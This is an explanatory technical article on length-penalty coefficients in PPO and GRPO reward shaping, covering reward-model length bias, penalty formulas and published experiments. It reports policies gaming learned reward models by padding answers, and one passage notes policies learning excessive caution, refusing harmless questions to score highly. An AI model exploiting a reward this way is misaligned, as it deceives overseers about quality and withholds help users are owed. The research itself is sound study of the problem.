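# Length penalty coefficients in PPO reward shaping, and how sensitive behaviour is to them

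## What does PPO optimise, and why do its answers grow longer?

A length penalty lowers the reward that a language model receives for a long answer during training, and the length coefficient, α, sets the size of the deduction. Developers use such penalties in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Reward shaping is a deliberate change to that score. The classic algorithm for the training step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Its best-known use in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second model trained to predict human preferences assigns the scores.

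### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model trained on large amounts of text on example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. The result is the starting policy. A policy is a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy as the reference model, π_ref.

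In the second step people compare answers. Each comparison yields a preference pair: a prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. From thousands of such pairs developers train a reward model, a network that gives any single answer a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

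Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss falls as the reward model scores preferred answers further above rejected ones, whatever the reason for the gap. If annotators pick the longer answer more than half the time, the model can reduce its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

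PPO comes in at the third step. It trains the policy to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own answers,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the KL coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. In each round, the policy samples answers and the reward model scores them. A value network estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%, PPO stops pushing it further in that round, which keeps each update small.

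The policy that this objective favours in the end has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose two answers to the same prompt are equally likely under the reference model, but one scores 0.1 higher because it has an extra sentence. With β = 0.04, a value from the experiments below, the longer answer is about twelve times (e^2.5) as likely at the optimum. A run of a few hundred steps may not reach the optimum, but it moves towards it, so a small, steady reward for length is enough to push answers towards greater length. The formula also implies that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

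Much of the newer research on length uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the others', so it needs no value network. Developers often pair it with verifiable rewards, which a program can compute without a reward model. For example, a correct solution to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

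### How much of the improvement is length

Researchers had reported since at least 2020 that answers grew longer during RLHF, and had mostly dismissed the growth as an artefact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of PPO's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained policies based on Llama-7B on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes used as preferences. RLCD contains synthetic assistant dialogues, in which a language model was instructed to write the worse answers.

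Mean answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack figure probably understates the growth, because Singhal and colleagues capped sampled answers at 256 tokens and the average reached that cap.

The reward models were the main cause of the growth in length. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and computed the correlation between score and length within each set. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The correlation within a prompt matters because the policy learns which of its possible answers to that prompt to make more likely. Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. When the team trained a reward model on harmlessness data, where a short refusal is often the safe choice, the correlation was about −0.3 and answers did not grow longer under PPO.

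The preference data favoured longer answers much less strongly than the reward models trained on it did. Always choosing the longer answer matches the recorded preference in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. But the WebGPT reward model was right only 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than that rule. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models' predictions stayed close to even on most of them. Confident predictions were mostly on pairs where the longer answer had been preferred, and confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter one had. Rebalancing the data removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. It barely helped on RLCD, where the correlation fell only to 0.62.

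Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's reward gain does not depend on a shift to longer answers. They sorted the answers of the supervised model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, then subtracted the supervised model's average reward from the PPO policy's within each bucket. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the gain at equal length. On WebGPT it was 0.02 out of an overall gain of 0.82, a share of about 2%. The share was 53% on Stack (0.48 of 0.89) and 27% on RLCD (0.25 of 0.94).

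The 2% is the least reliable of these figures because PPO made the WebGPT answers so much longer that few length buckets held answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues so repeated the analysis with β raised to 0.12, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens, and got shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Length still dominates on two of the three datasets. Stack may look better partly because its answers started near the cap and had little room to grow.

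The method also cannot distinguish useful added text from padding. If a longer answer contains a second correct explanation, its higher score counts as a gain from length, just as it would if the answer repeated itself. The shares measure only how much the policy improved at a given length.

A second experiment removed the reward model altogether. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with the reward

1 − |length/L − 1|

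which peaks when the answer reaches a target length L (156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD) and ignores the answer's content. They then had a panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compare each policy's answers with those of the supervised model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, with its mean length in tokens in brackets.

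| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, a reward that ignores content did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues concede that the simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers. That bias could explain the whole result on Stack, where picking the longest of eight supervised answers did nearly as well as any training. It does not explain the results on WebGPT or RLCD, where the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those of the length-only policy but won far less often. PPO must therefore have changed something besides the token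 count. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty pushes the policy to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text instead. The β = 0 row fits this explanation, with longer answers and lower win rates on both datasets, but nobody examined the texts closely enough to settle the question.

Some of the growth in length may be what users want, since a longer answer can be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own method for removing the bias, noting that people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one and sometimes ask for detail outright. The true correlation between length and human preference may well be above zero, so a penalty that returned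 answers to their original length could remove useful material along with the padding. In the WebGPT rows of the table, the length-only policy added 18 tokens to the supervised model's average and won 56% of comparisons, while ordinary PPO added 130 and won 58%, which suggests that some of PPO's extra length is padding.

### Whether reward models still have the bias

The reward models in those experiments date from 2023, and developers have since worked to remove length bias from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: an older one based on the small language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. For each grade-school maths problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer.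 The wordy versions averaged 477 words, against 171 for the shorter correct answers. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is wordy or short.

The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was wordy. All four newer models had the opposite bias. The most affected, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81.2% on concise answers to 56.2% on wordy ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the developers overcorrecting on maths when they curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

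On the general prompts in RewardBench 2, reward rises with length in all five models when answers are pooled across prompts, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Pooling can mislead, though, because some prompts call for answers that are both longer and better. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only about 0.10 in absolute value. This figure is more comparable to the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, and it is much lower, even allowing for different prompts and models.

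The improvement takes deliberate work. Zhao and colleagues trained new reward models in the ordinary way on dialogue preferences from Anthropic. The models identified the preferred answer about 81% of the time when it was the longer of the two. When it was the shorter, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right 57% of the time and one built on Gemma2-9B only 48%, slightly worse than chance. The bias was also nonlinear. Reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed deduction per token can match only part of that curve.

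Answers can lengthen sharply even with a modern reward model, and the extra length does not always improve them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model using GRPO with no length penalty. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested. On one benchmark, answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens and the score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On another, answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

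## What does the coefficient mean when the penalty is subtracted?

An additive penalty subtracts reward for length, and its coefficient sets how much is subtracted per token. A longer answer scores higher only if the extra text raises the reward by more than that amount per token. Published formulas express this amount in different units, which makes coefficients hard to compare. For example, a coefficient of 0.1 in one of the papers below subtracts about a fortieth as much per token as a coefficient of 0.001 in another.

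### A flat price

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used the plainest version. If an answer has L tokens and reward R, its shaped reward is

R − αL

The unit of α is reward per token. Chen and colleagues tried four values from 0.00005 to 0.001 in their PPO runs. Their starting model averaged 220 tokens per answer, so the penalty reduced the reward for a typical answer by between 0.011 and 0.22.

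The penalty affects the policy only by lowering the reward of longer answers more than that of shorter answers to the same prompt. Any amount subtracted equally from every answer's reward drops out of the advantage (in PPO, once the value network has learned to predict it).

Suppose one answer has 120 tokens and scores 0.6, and another has 240 tokens and scores 0.9. The shaped rewards are equal when 0.6 − 120α = 0.9 − 240α, which gives the break-even price:

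α = (0.9 − 0.6) / (240 − 120) = 0.0025 per token

At α = 0.001, the shaped reward is 0.48 for the shorter answer and 0.66 for the longer one, a difference of 0.18. Raising α to 0.004 changes the rewards to 0.12 and −0.06, which puts the shorter answer ahead by the same margin.

Two answers of different lengths score equally when the coefficient equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their lengths. A given α reverses the order of a pair if the longer answer has the higher reward but gains less than α per extra token. It leaves the other pairs in order.

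With a Bradley–Terry reward model, a reward gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer. A coefficient of 0.0025 per token subtracts 0.3 for 120 extra tokens, so the longer answer gets a higher net reward only if the predicted chance that annotators prefer it is above 57%.

### A price tied to the spread of rewards

Singhal and colleagues used a different formula in their PPO experiments:

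R + (1 − L/N)σ

N is a length in tokens, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. Multiplying out gives R + σ − (σ/N)L. The standalone σ is the same for every answer in a batch, so it has almost no effect on the advantage. The last term subtracts σ/N for each token, so N extra tokens lower the reward by one standard deviation. The formula has no separate α, and a larger N makes the penalty weaker.

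In the main text, Singhal and colleagues describe N as a maximum length that PPO should not exceed, but in the appendix they set it to roughly the supervised model's mean length: 50 tokens on RLCD, 100 on WebGPT and 200 on Stack. With N at the mean, a shorter-than-average answer earns a bonus and a longer one takes a deduction.

The bonus changes little, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which answer scores highest. N matters much more, since it sets the penalty per token. The appendix gives N as 50 tokens, but RLCD answers were capped at 156 tokens during training. Anyone who mistook that cap for N would apply about a third of the penalty per token. Singhal and colleagues do report similar patterns with other values of N.

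In the example of the two answers, let σ be 0.4. If N is 400, a plausible maximum length, the penalty is 0.001 per token and the longer answer scores higher. If N is 100, a plausible mean length, the penalty is 0.004 per token and the shorter answer scores higher. The two answers score the same when N is 160.

### A price that starts past a threshold

Both formulas so far charge for the first token as much as for the thousandth. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves most answers alone. The team trained a reasoning model on maths problems with a variant of GRPO and added this term to the reward:

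- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- −(L − 16,384)/4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480

The deduction rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. Each token in that range adds 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, to the deduction, and earlier tokens add nothing. This gradual penalty replaces the common practice of giving a bad reward to any answer that hits the limit. The DAPO paper argues that this practice adds noise to training, because sound reasoning can lose its reward just for running too long.

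Two answers that are both below the threshold keep their original ranking whatever the per-token penalty. If only the longer one is past it, the penalty applies only to the part of the length gap above the threshold. For example, if the ramp is scaled down to run from 200 to 300 tokens, the 240-token answer is penalized for 40 of its 120 extra tokens, and the break-even penalty per token triples to 0.3/40 = 0.0075. The table shows the three formulas side by side.

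| Formula | Setting | Price per token | 120-token answer | 240-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R − αL | α = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.48 | **0.66** |
| R − αL | α = 0.004 | 0.004 | **0.12** | −0.06 |
| R + (1 − L/N)σ, σ = 0.4 | N = 400 | 0.001 | 0.88 | **1.06** |
| R + (1 − L/N)σ, σ = 0.4 | N = 100 | 0.004 | **0.52** | 0.34 |
| Ramp from 200 to 300 tokens | deduction reaches 0.4 | 0.004 past 200 | 0.60 | **0.74** |
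| Ramp from 200 to 300 tokens | deduction reaches 1 | 0.01 past 200 | **0.60** | 0.50 |

At a penalty of 0.004 per token, the first two formulas give the shorter answer the higher reward, while the ramp still favours the longer one. The per-token penalty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it applies to.

### Coefficients that are not prices

Many published coefficients set the total penalty over some length, so the penalty per token is the coefficient divided by that length. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, trained maths models using GRPO with the penalty αL/L_max, where L_max is the longest answer allowed. They set α to 0.1 and L_max to 4,096, so the penalty per token is 0.1/4,096, or about 0.000024. This is about forty times smaller than the penalty per token from a coefficient of 0.001 in the plain formula.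 In their reward a correct solution is worth 0.9 and the penalty cannot exceed 0.1, so a wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one by being short. If they had halved L_max and kept α at 0.1, the penalty per token would have doubled.

The DAPO ramp has the same problem in software. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for an open-source implementation, `penalty_factor` is the deduction at the end of the ramp, so the penalty per token is that factor divided by the ramp's width. A developer who shortens the ramp from 4,096 tokens to 1,024 and leaves the factor at 1 quadruples the penalty for each token on it.

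NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* also sets the equivalent coefficient to 1.0, but with the comment "Penalty per excess token". If the comment were correct, an answer at the end of the ramp would lose 4,096 points, whereas the DAPO formula deducts 1. A developer who believed the comment and entered 0.00024, the actual deduction per token, would reduce that maximum deduction from 1 to 0.00024.

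In some formulas, the penalty per token differs from prompt to prompt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* lists several, including the one from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For correct answers, its length term falls linearly from 0.5 at the length of the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 at the length of the longest. The coefficient is therefore the difference in reward between correct answers at those two lengths, however far apart they are. Each extra token lowers the reward by 1/100 of the coefficient if the longest answer is 100 tokens longer than the shortest, but by only 1/4,000 if it is 4,000 tokens longer.

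### The price that removes the correlation

The break-even price concerns one pair of answers. For a whole set of answers, a natural target is the α at which the shaped reward no longer rises or falls with length on average. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and for the plain penalty it is

Cov(R − αL, L) = Cov(R, L) − α Var(L)

This is zero when

α* = Cov(R, L) / Var(L) = ρ · s_R / s_L

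where ρ is the correlation between reward and length, and s_R and s_L are their standard deviations. The same quantity is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of reward against length. With only two answers, α* is their break-even price.

Overshooting α* does not just remove more of the bias. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* derives the variance of a reward with an additive length term, which for the plain penalty is

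Var(R) + α² Var(L) − 2α Cov(R, L)

The variance of the shaped reward is smallest at α*, where it is 1 − ρ² times the original variance. At 2α*, the variance returns to its original value, and the covariance with length has its original size but the opposite sign. For the WebGPT reward model, whose correlation with length is 0.72, α* brings the correlation to zero and 2α* brings it to −0.72, so at 2α* the shaped reward favours short answers as strongly as the original favoured long ones.

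Even at α*, reward can still depend on length. If we add a third answer to the example, with 360 tokens and a score of 0.8, α* for the three is about 0.00083 and the shaped rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. Reward no longer correlates linearly with length, but the answer of middle length has a clear advantage. Chen and colleagues give this limitation as one reason the penalty did less well than their own remedy, which separates length from quality inside the reward model. It can only be part of the explanation, because they trained their reward model against linear correlation alone, and its rank correlation with length (Kendall's measure, which does not assume a straight line) still fell from 0.42 to about 0.01.

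A curve can follow the length bias more closely than a single coefficient can. Zhao and colleagues first train a reward model as usual, then train a small second network to predict its scores from the answer's length alone. The slope of the fitted curve at any length is in effect the coefficient for that length, high where reward climbs steeply and near zero where it is flat.

Zero correlation may also be the wrong target. To the extent that length reflects real quality, α* is too high a price.

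### Why the right price moves during training

Chen and colleagues criticised the formula Singhal and colleagues used because σ/N depends on the spread of rewards but not on their covariance with length. They pointed out that this covariance keeps changing during reinforcement learning because the policy's answers change. They instead made α a constant and tuned it by hand, which is simpler but does not account for the changing covariance either.

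A well-chosen α can become too large during training, because α* falls as the lengths of the policy's answers become more varied. Suppose that training begins with ρ = 0.5, s_R = 0.4 and a standard deviation of 40 tokens in length, and the developer sets α equal to α*, which is 0.005. If the standard deviation later reaches 80 tokens while ρ and s_R stay the same, α* falls to 0.0025. The unchanged α is then twice the right value, and the shaped reward has a correlation of −0.5 with length.

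A curved length bias, like the one Zhao and colleagues found to flatten at about 100 tokens, can have the same effect. A coefficient fitted to answers of 50 to 100 tokens would be too high for a policy whose answers had grown to 200 tokens, where extra length adds no reward.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) provides some evidence that a correction for length can stop working when the answers change. The experiments used ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers had already adjusted it to reduce its preference for long answers. The adjustment worked on the kind of answers its developers had fitted it to, but Matrenok and colleagues saw the bias return on chats that differed from those. Although their experiments did not involve PPO, PPO also moves a policy away from the answers it started with.

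To compare their trained models fairly, Matrenok and colleagues fitted a fresh correction for each one. For every prompt, they expressed an answer's reward and length as distances from the reference model's averages, in standard deviations. They then fitted one slope k across all of a model's answers and subtracted the part of the reward that length predicted:

R − k · s_R · (L − mean length) / s_L

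The mean and both standard deviations come from the reference model's answers to that prompt. Each token therefore reduces the reward by k · s_R/s_L, which is the decorrelating coefficient with separate standard deviations for each prompt. The correction was used only to evaluate finished models. Using it in training would require re-estimating k as the policy changed, as some adaptive methods do with their coefficients.

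### Why a coefficient does not transfer

A value of α that works with one reward model may be far too high or too low for another, because reward has no standard unit. Singhal and colleagues report average rewards of −0.45 on WebGPT, 0.05 on Stack and 4.4 on RLCD for their supervised models before PPO, and warn against comparing rewards across these settings. The different starting points don't affect the choice of α, since a constant added to every reward cancels, but the different scales do.

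The reward gains that Singhal and colleagues reported give a rough estimate of how much reward came from each extra token on each dataset. Subtracting the gain at equal length from the total gain, then dividing by the number of tokens that PPO added, gives about 0.006 per token on WebGPT, 0.008 on Stack and 0.020 on RLCD. An α of 0.01 would be larger than the reward from each extra token on the first two datasets and half of it on the third.

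ArmoRM's scores lie in a much narrower range. In one set of runs by Matrenok and colleagues, training raised the average score from 0.152 to at most 0.197. With a coefficient of 0.001 per token, the highest that Chen and colleagues tried with PPO, 45 extra tokens would cancel that gain.

If a new reward model's scores are ten times as large but otherwise identical, α must also be ten times as large to keep every pair of answers in the same order. The KL coefficient β needs the same change, or the policy will respond to the same rankings far more strongly. Matrenok and colleagues raised β a hundredfold when they moved the REBEL method from chat to programming tasks, with one factor of ten because reward differences were about ten times larger and another for caution. Their own method avoids the adjustment for reward scale by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference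 model's answers that score no higher. A per-token penalty subtracted from such a reward would at least have a fixed unit.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, or multiplying the penalty by it as Singhal and colleagues did, also corrects for the scale, but not for ρ, the correlation between reward and length. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations of 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca, all measured on the same dialogue data. Even with rewards on a common scale, the BLOOMZ model would need about twice the coefficient of the Alpaca model to remove the correlation. For a reward model that already gives short answers higher rewards, like the harmlessness model that Singhal and colleagues trained, α* is negative, and any positive coefficient adds to the bias.

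Verifiable rewards have a fixed scale, but the scale varies between developers. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer that incurs the full length penalty of 1 scores 0, still one point more than a short wrong answer. In the many other systems where a wrong answer scores 0, the same penalty would give both answers the same score, and the policy would get no extra reward for using the full length to solve the problem correctly. NVIDIA's example configuration avoids this by rescaling rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1.

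## What happened when length was penalised in PPO with a learned reward model?

Direct evidence on length penalties in PPO is scarce and mostly old. Singhal and colleagues tested one penalty in 2023, and *ODIN* tested several strengths in 2024, both on 7-billion-parameter models that are now outdated. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a length penalty as a baseline on somewhat newer models. Most of the 2026 experiments used GRPO instead of PPO. No published study seems to have varied only the penalty coefficient α in PPO with a learned reward model and reported the effect of each value.

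### Training runs that stalled

Singhal and colleagues added their penalty to the PPO set-up in which they had measured the growth in length, and set N near the starting model's mean length. In two of the three penalised runs, those on WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training, so the team left them out of its results.

Training with the length penalty worked on RLCD. Answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 59 for the supervised model and 94 after standard PPO. The average reward was 5.20, compared with 4.4 and 5.50 respectively. The penalised policy achieved 73% of standard PPO's reward gain over the supervised model with 37% of the extra tokens. It still lost to standard PPO, winning 44% of comparisons judged by simulated annotators. Those annotators may favour long answers, so some of the deficit could reflect the shorter length rather than a loss of anything useful to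 a user.

The team tried four changes to PPO, including the length penalty. Reward scaling subtracts a moving average from each reward and divides the result by a moving standard deviation. Another tripled the KL coefficient β, from 0.04 to 0.12. The last replaced answers above a length threshold with other answers from the batch in the update. The table gives each policy's win rate against standard PPO, with its mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

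| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| β raised to 0.12 | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Long answers left out | 48% (127) | failed | failed |

Of the three changes for which training worked on RLCD, the length penalty gave the shortest answers, and its win rate was no worse than the others'. With 500 prompts the standard error is about two points, so the differences between 41%, 43% and 44% could be noise. More surprisingly, reward scaling cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no reduction in win rate, even though it contains no length term. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation changes its size relative to the KL penalty, so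 reward scaling may partly have the same effect as changing β.

Singhal and colleagues interpret the failed runs as further evidence of how much PPO relies on length, since the policy improves little else once longer answers stop raising the reward. That fits WebGPT, where only 2% of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of equal length. It fits Stack poorly, because the penalised run failed even though more than half of the gain remained at equal length, while the penalised RLCD run trained with 27% remaining.

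The penalty may have been too strong on the two datasets that failed. Readers can't check this because the paper gives no value for σ, the spread of rewards that sets the penalty per token. The set-up may also have been fragile. Training updated only a small set of added weights, in runs of 150 to 200 steps, and the team found that its stability depended heavily on β and the batch size. Values of β above 0.12 also impeded training, as did leaving out long answers on two datasets. Failure to converge in this set-up is therefore weaker evidence against length penalties than it first appears.

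The study gives no numbers on sensitivity to the coefficient, but other values of N gave similar patterns. In a footnote, the team reports trying several variants, including a deduction that starts past a length threshold, which failed in similar ways: "Generally stricter versions of these constraints hamper convergence." So a stronger penalty made failure more likely, but the team doesn't specify how strong was too strong, or whether training degraded gradually as the penalty increased.

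Changing the reward model's training data worked better on Stack. Ordinary PPO against the reward model trained on rebalanced preference data produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. But the same method failed to train on WebGPT, and on RLCD it gave 82 tokens and a 44% win rate, the same rate as the penalty with slightly longer answers.

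### Comparing policies at the same length

A single win rate cannot separate the effect of a penalty from the judge's general preference for long answers. *ODIN* therefore trained many policies with each method and plotted each policy's score against its mean length. The upper edge of a method's points, called its Pareto front, shows the best score the method reached at each length. If one method's front lies above another's, it produced better answers at the same length, and the judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the gap.

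The team trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. The win score is

50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

so a policy level with the starting model gets 50, and one that wins 45% of comparisons and loses 25% gets 70.

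The team tried α at 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 per token in PPO. It also tried six values from 0.000001 to 0.001 in ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's value network with the reward of the policy's own most likely answer. The penalty raised the front under both algorithms.

We can learn less about α from that result than the size of the grid suggests, because the paper pools all the penalised runs into one front and never breaks the scores down by coefficient. A reader cannot tell whether 0.001 did better than 0.00005, or whether any run went wrong. The team also lacked the computing power to do as many runs with the penalty as without, so they compared only runs whose other settings matched.

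The matching introduced its own bias. For each combination of the other settings, there could be one unpenalised PPO run but up to four penalised ones, one for each α, and *ODIN* notes that penalised PPO tended to have more data points. A front records only the best results, so extra runs raise it even if the penalty has no effect. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the extra runs.

The *ODIN* plot for PPO also covers only lengths of about 185 to 220 tokens, and the starting model averaged 220, so the penalty had little growth to prevent in the PPO runs that isolate it. *ODIN* warns that answers under 210 tokens may be of lower quality. The ReMax plot covers about 210 to 260 tokens and tests the penalty where answers had grown, but with a different algorithm.

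A larger β held length down but also lowered the win score. A tighter limit on how far PPO moves a token's probability in one round raised the front by about 2.5 points. Both effects changed once the team clipped extreme rewards. The team found no simple rule for tuning the settings together, so the best α for one combination may be a poor choice for another.

The main alternative to the penalty in the study was a reward model with two outputs. Both are linear functions of the same internal features, and their sum is trained to predict which answer people preferred. An extra loss term pushes one output to correlate with length as strongly as possible and the other not to correlate with it, and a further term keeps the two from using the same features. For reinforcement learning, the team discards the length output and uses the other as the reward, so there is no α to tune.

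ODIN's Pareto front lay above the length penalty's under both PPO and ReMax. The penalty was given more attempts in this comparison, so this is the firmer of the two results. *ODIN* reports that the correlation between reward and length on held-out data fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. *Loose lips sink ships*, which made an earlier change to the reward model, reduced the correlation much less, from 0.39 to 0.30 with BLOOMZ and from 0.18 to 0.15 with Alpaca. It used a small model to capture the length bias and a larger one to learn the rest.

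Even the two-output model still favoured longer answers somewhat. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 45.4% of the time, which is below chance, when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. One likely reason is that training measured the correlation between reward and length across answers to different prompts, and a reward can be uncorrelated with length across prompts but still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

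Eight college students then compared policies from the wider search at similar mean lengths, between 230 and 260 tokens, on 60 prompts per group. They preferred the policies trained on the two-output reward to those trained with a length penalty, by a margin that grew with length. The paper also gives a hand-picked example of the padding that can remain under a length penalty, which applies equally to every token and so doesn't target the unnecessary ones. Asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the penalised PPO policy corrects the sum, repeats the correction and closes with pleasantries, using 69 tokens, while the policy trained on the two-output reward uses 18.

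### A penalty that helped

Miao and colleagues studied energy loss, the drop in the total size of a model's internal activations across its final layer. They found that it rises as a policy learns to exploit the reward model, and built EPPO, a version of PPO that reduces the reward when energy loss rises. They compared EPPO with other methods, including PPO with a length penalty, on general dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, using Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The length penalty used the formula from Singhal and colleagues, with N set to 250 tokens for dialogue and 100 for summaries.

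The published tables only compare EPPO with each rival, so the rivals can only be compared with each other indirectly. In all sixteen combinations of model and test set, EPPO won less often against PPO with the length penalty than against PPO without it. On Llama3-8B, for example, EPPO beat plain PPO in 68% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and penalised PPO in 58%. On the summaries, the figures were 66% and 46%.

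This is the opposite of the RLCD result, where the penalised policy lost to the standard one. At least two differences between the experiments could account for this, the first being the baseline. Miao and colleagues list PPO with a KL penalty as a separate method, so their plain PPO apparently ran without one, and GPT-4's assessment of it fell sharply late in training. With the two Llama models, EPPO beat plain PPO more often than it beat the supervised model on all three dialogue tests, which suggests that plain PPO had finished below its own starting point. Almost any constraint would help such a run. Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B showed the same pattern of wins only on the harmlessness prompts, so this explanation fits those models less well. On RLCD, a KL penalty was already constraining the policy before the length penalty was added.

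The second difference is that, relative to the spread of rewards, the penalty per token was five times as large on RLCD, with N at 50, as in these dialogue runs, with N at 250. The milder penalty may have been closer to the right size, but we can't tell because each task was run with only one value of N.

The length penalty made training more stable, but the penalised policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, still declined towards the end because the policies found other ways to score highly with the reward model. Miao and colleagues give the example of excessive caution. A policy that answers a harmless question with a refusal and safety advice does not rely on length for its reward, so penalising length does not discourage it.

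Whether a length penalty or a KL penalty worked better depended on the task. The length penalty did better on summaries with all four models, but the KL penalty did better on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. This may be because brevity is part of what makes a summary good, while a good answer to a general question may need to be longer. The pattern does not seem specific to GPT-4 as the judge, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a pair of human annotators ranked the two penalties in the same order when they judged the Llama3-8B policies. However, the KL penalty had an advantage because the team chose its coefficient β from five values.

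These experiments also give some independent support to the two-output reward model. With Llama3-8B, EPPO beat PPO trained on that reward less often than it beat PPO with the length penalty on all four test sets, though the difference on AlpacaFarm was small (56% versus 58%).

### Lost quality or lost padding

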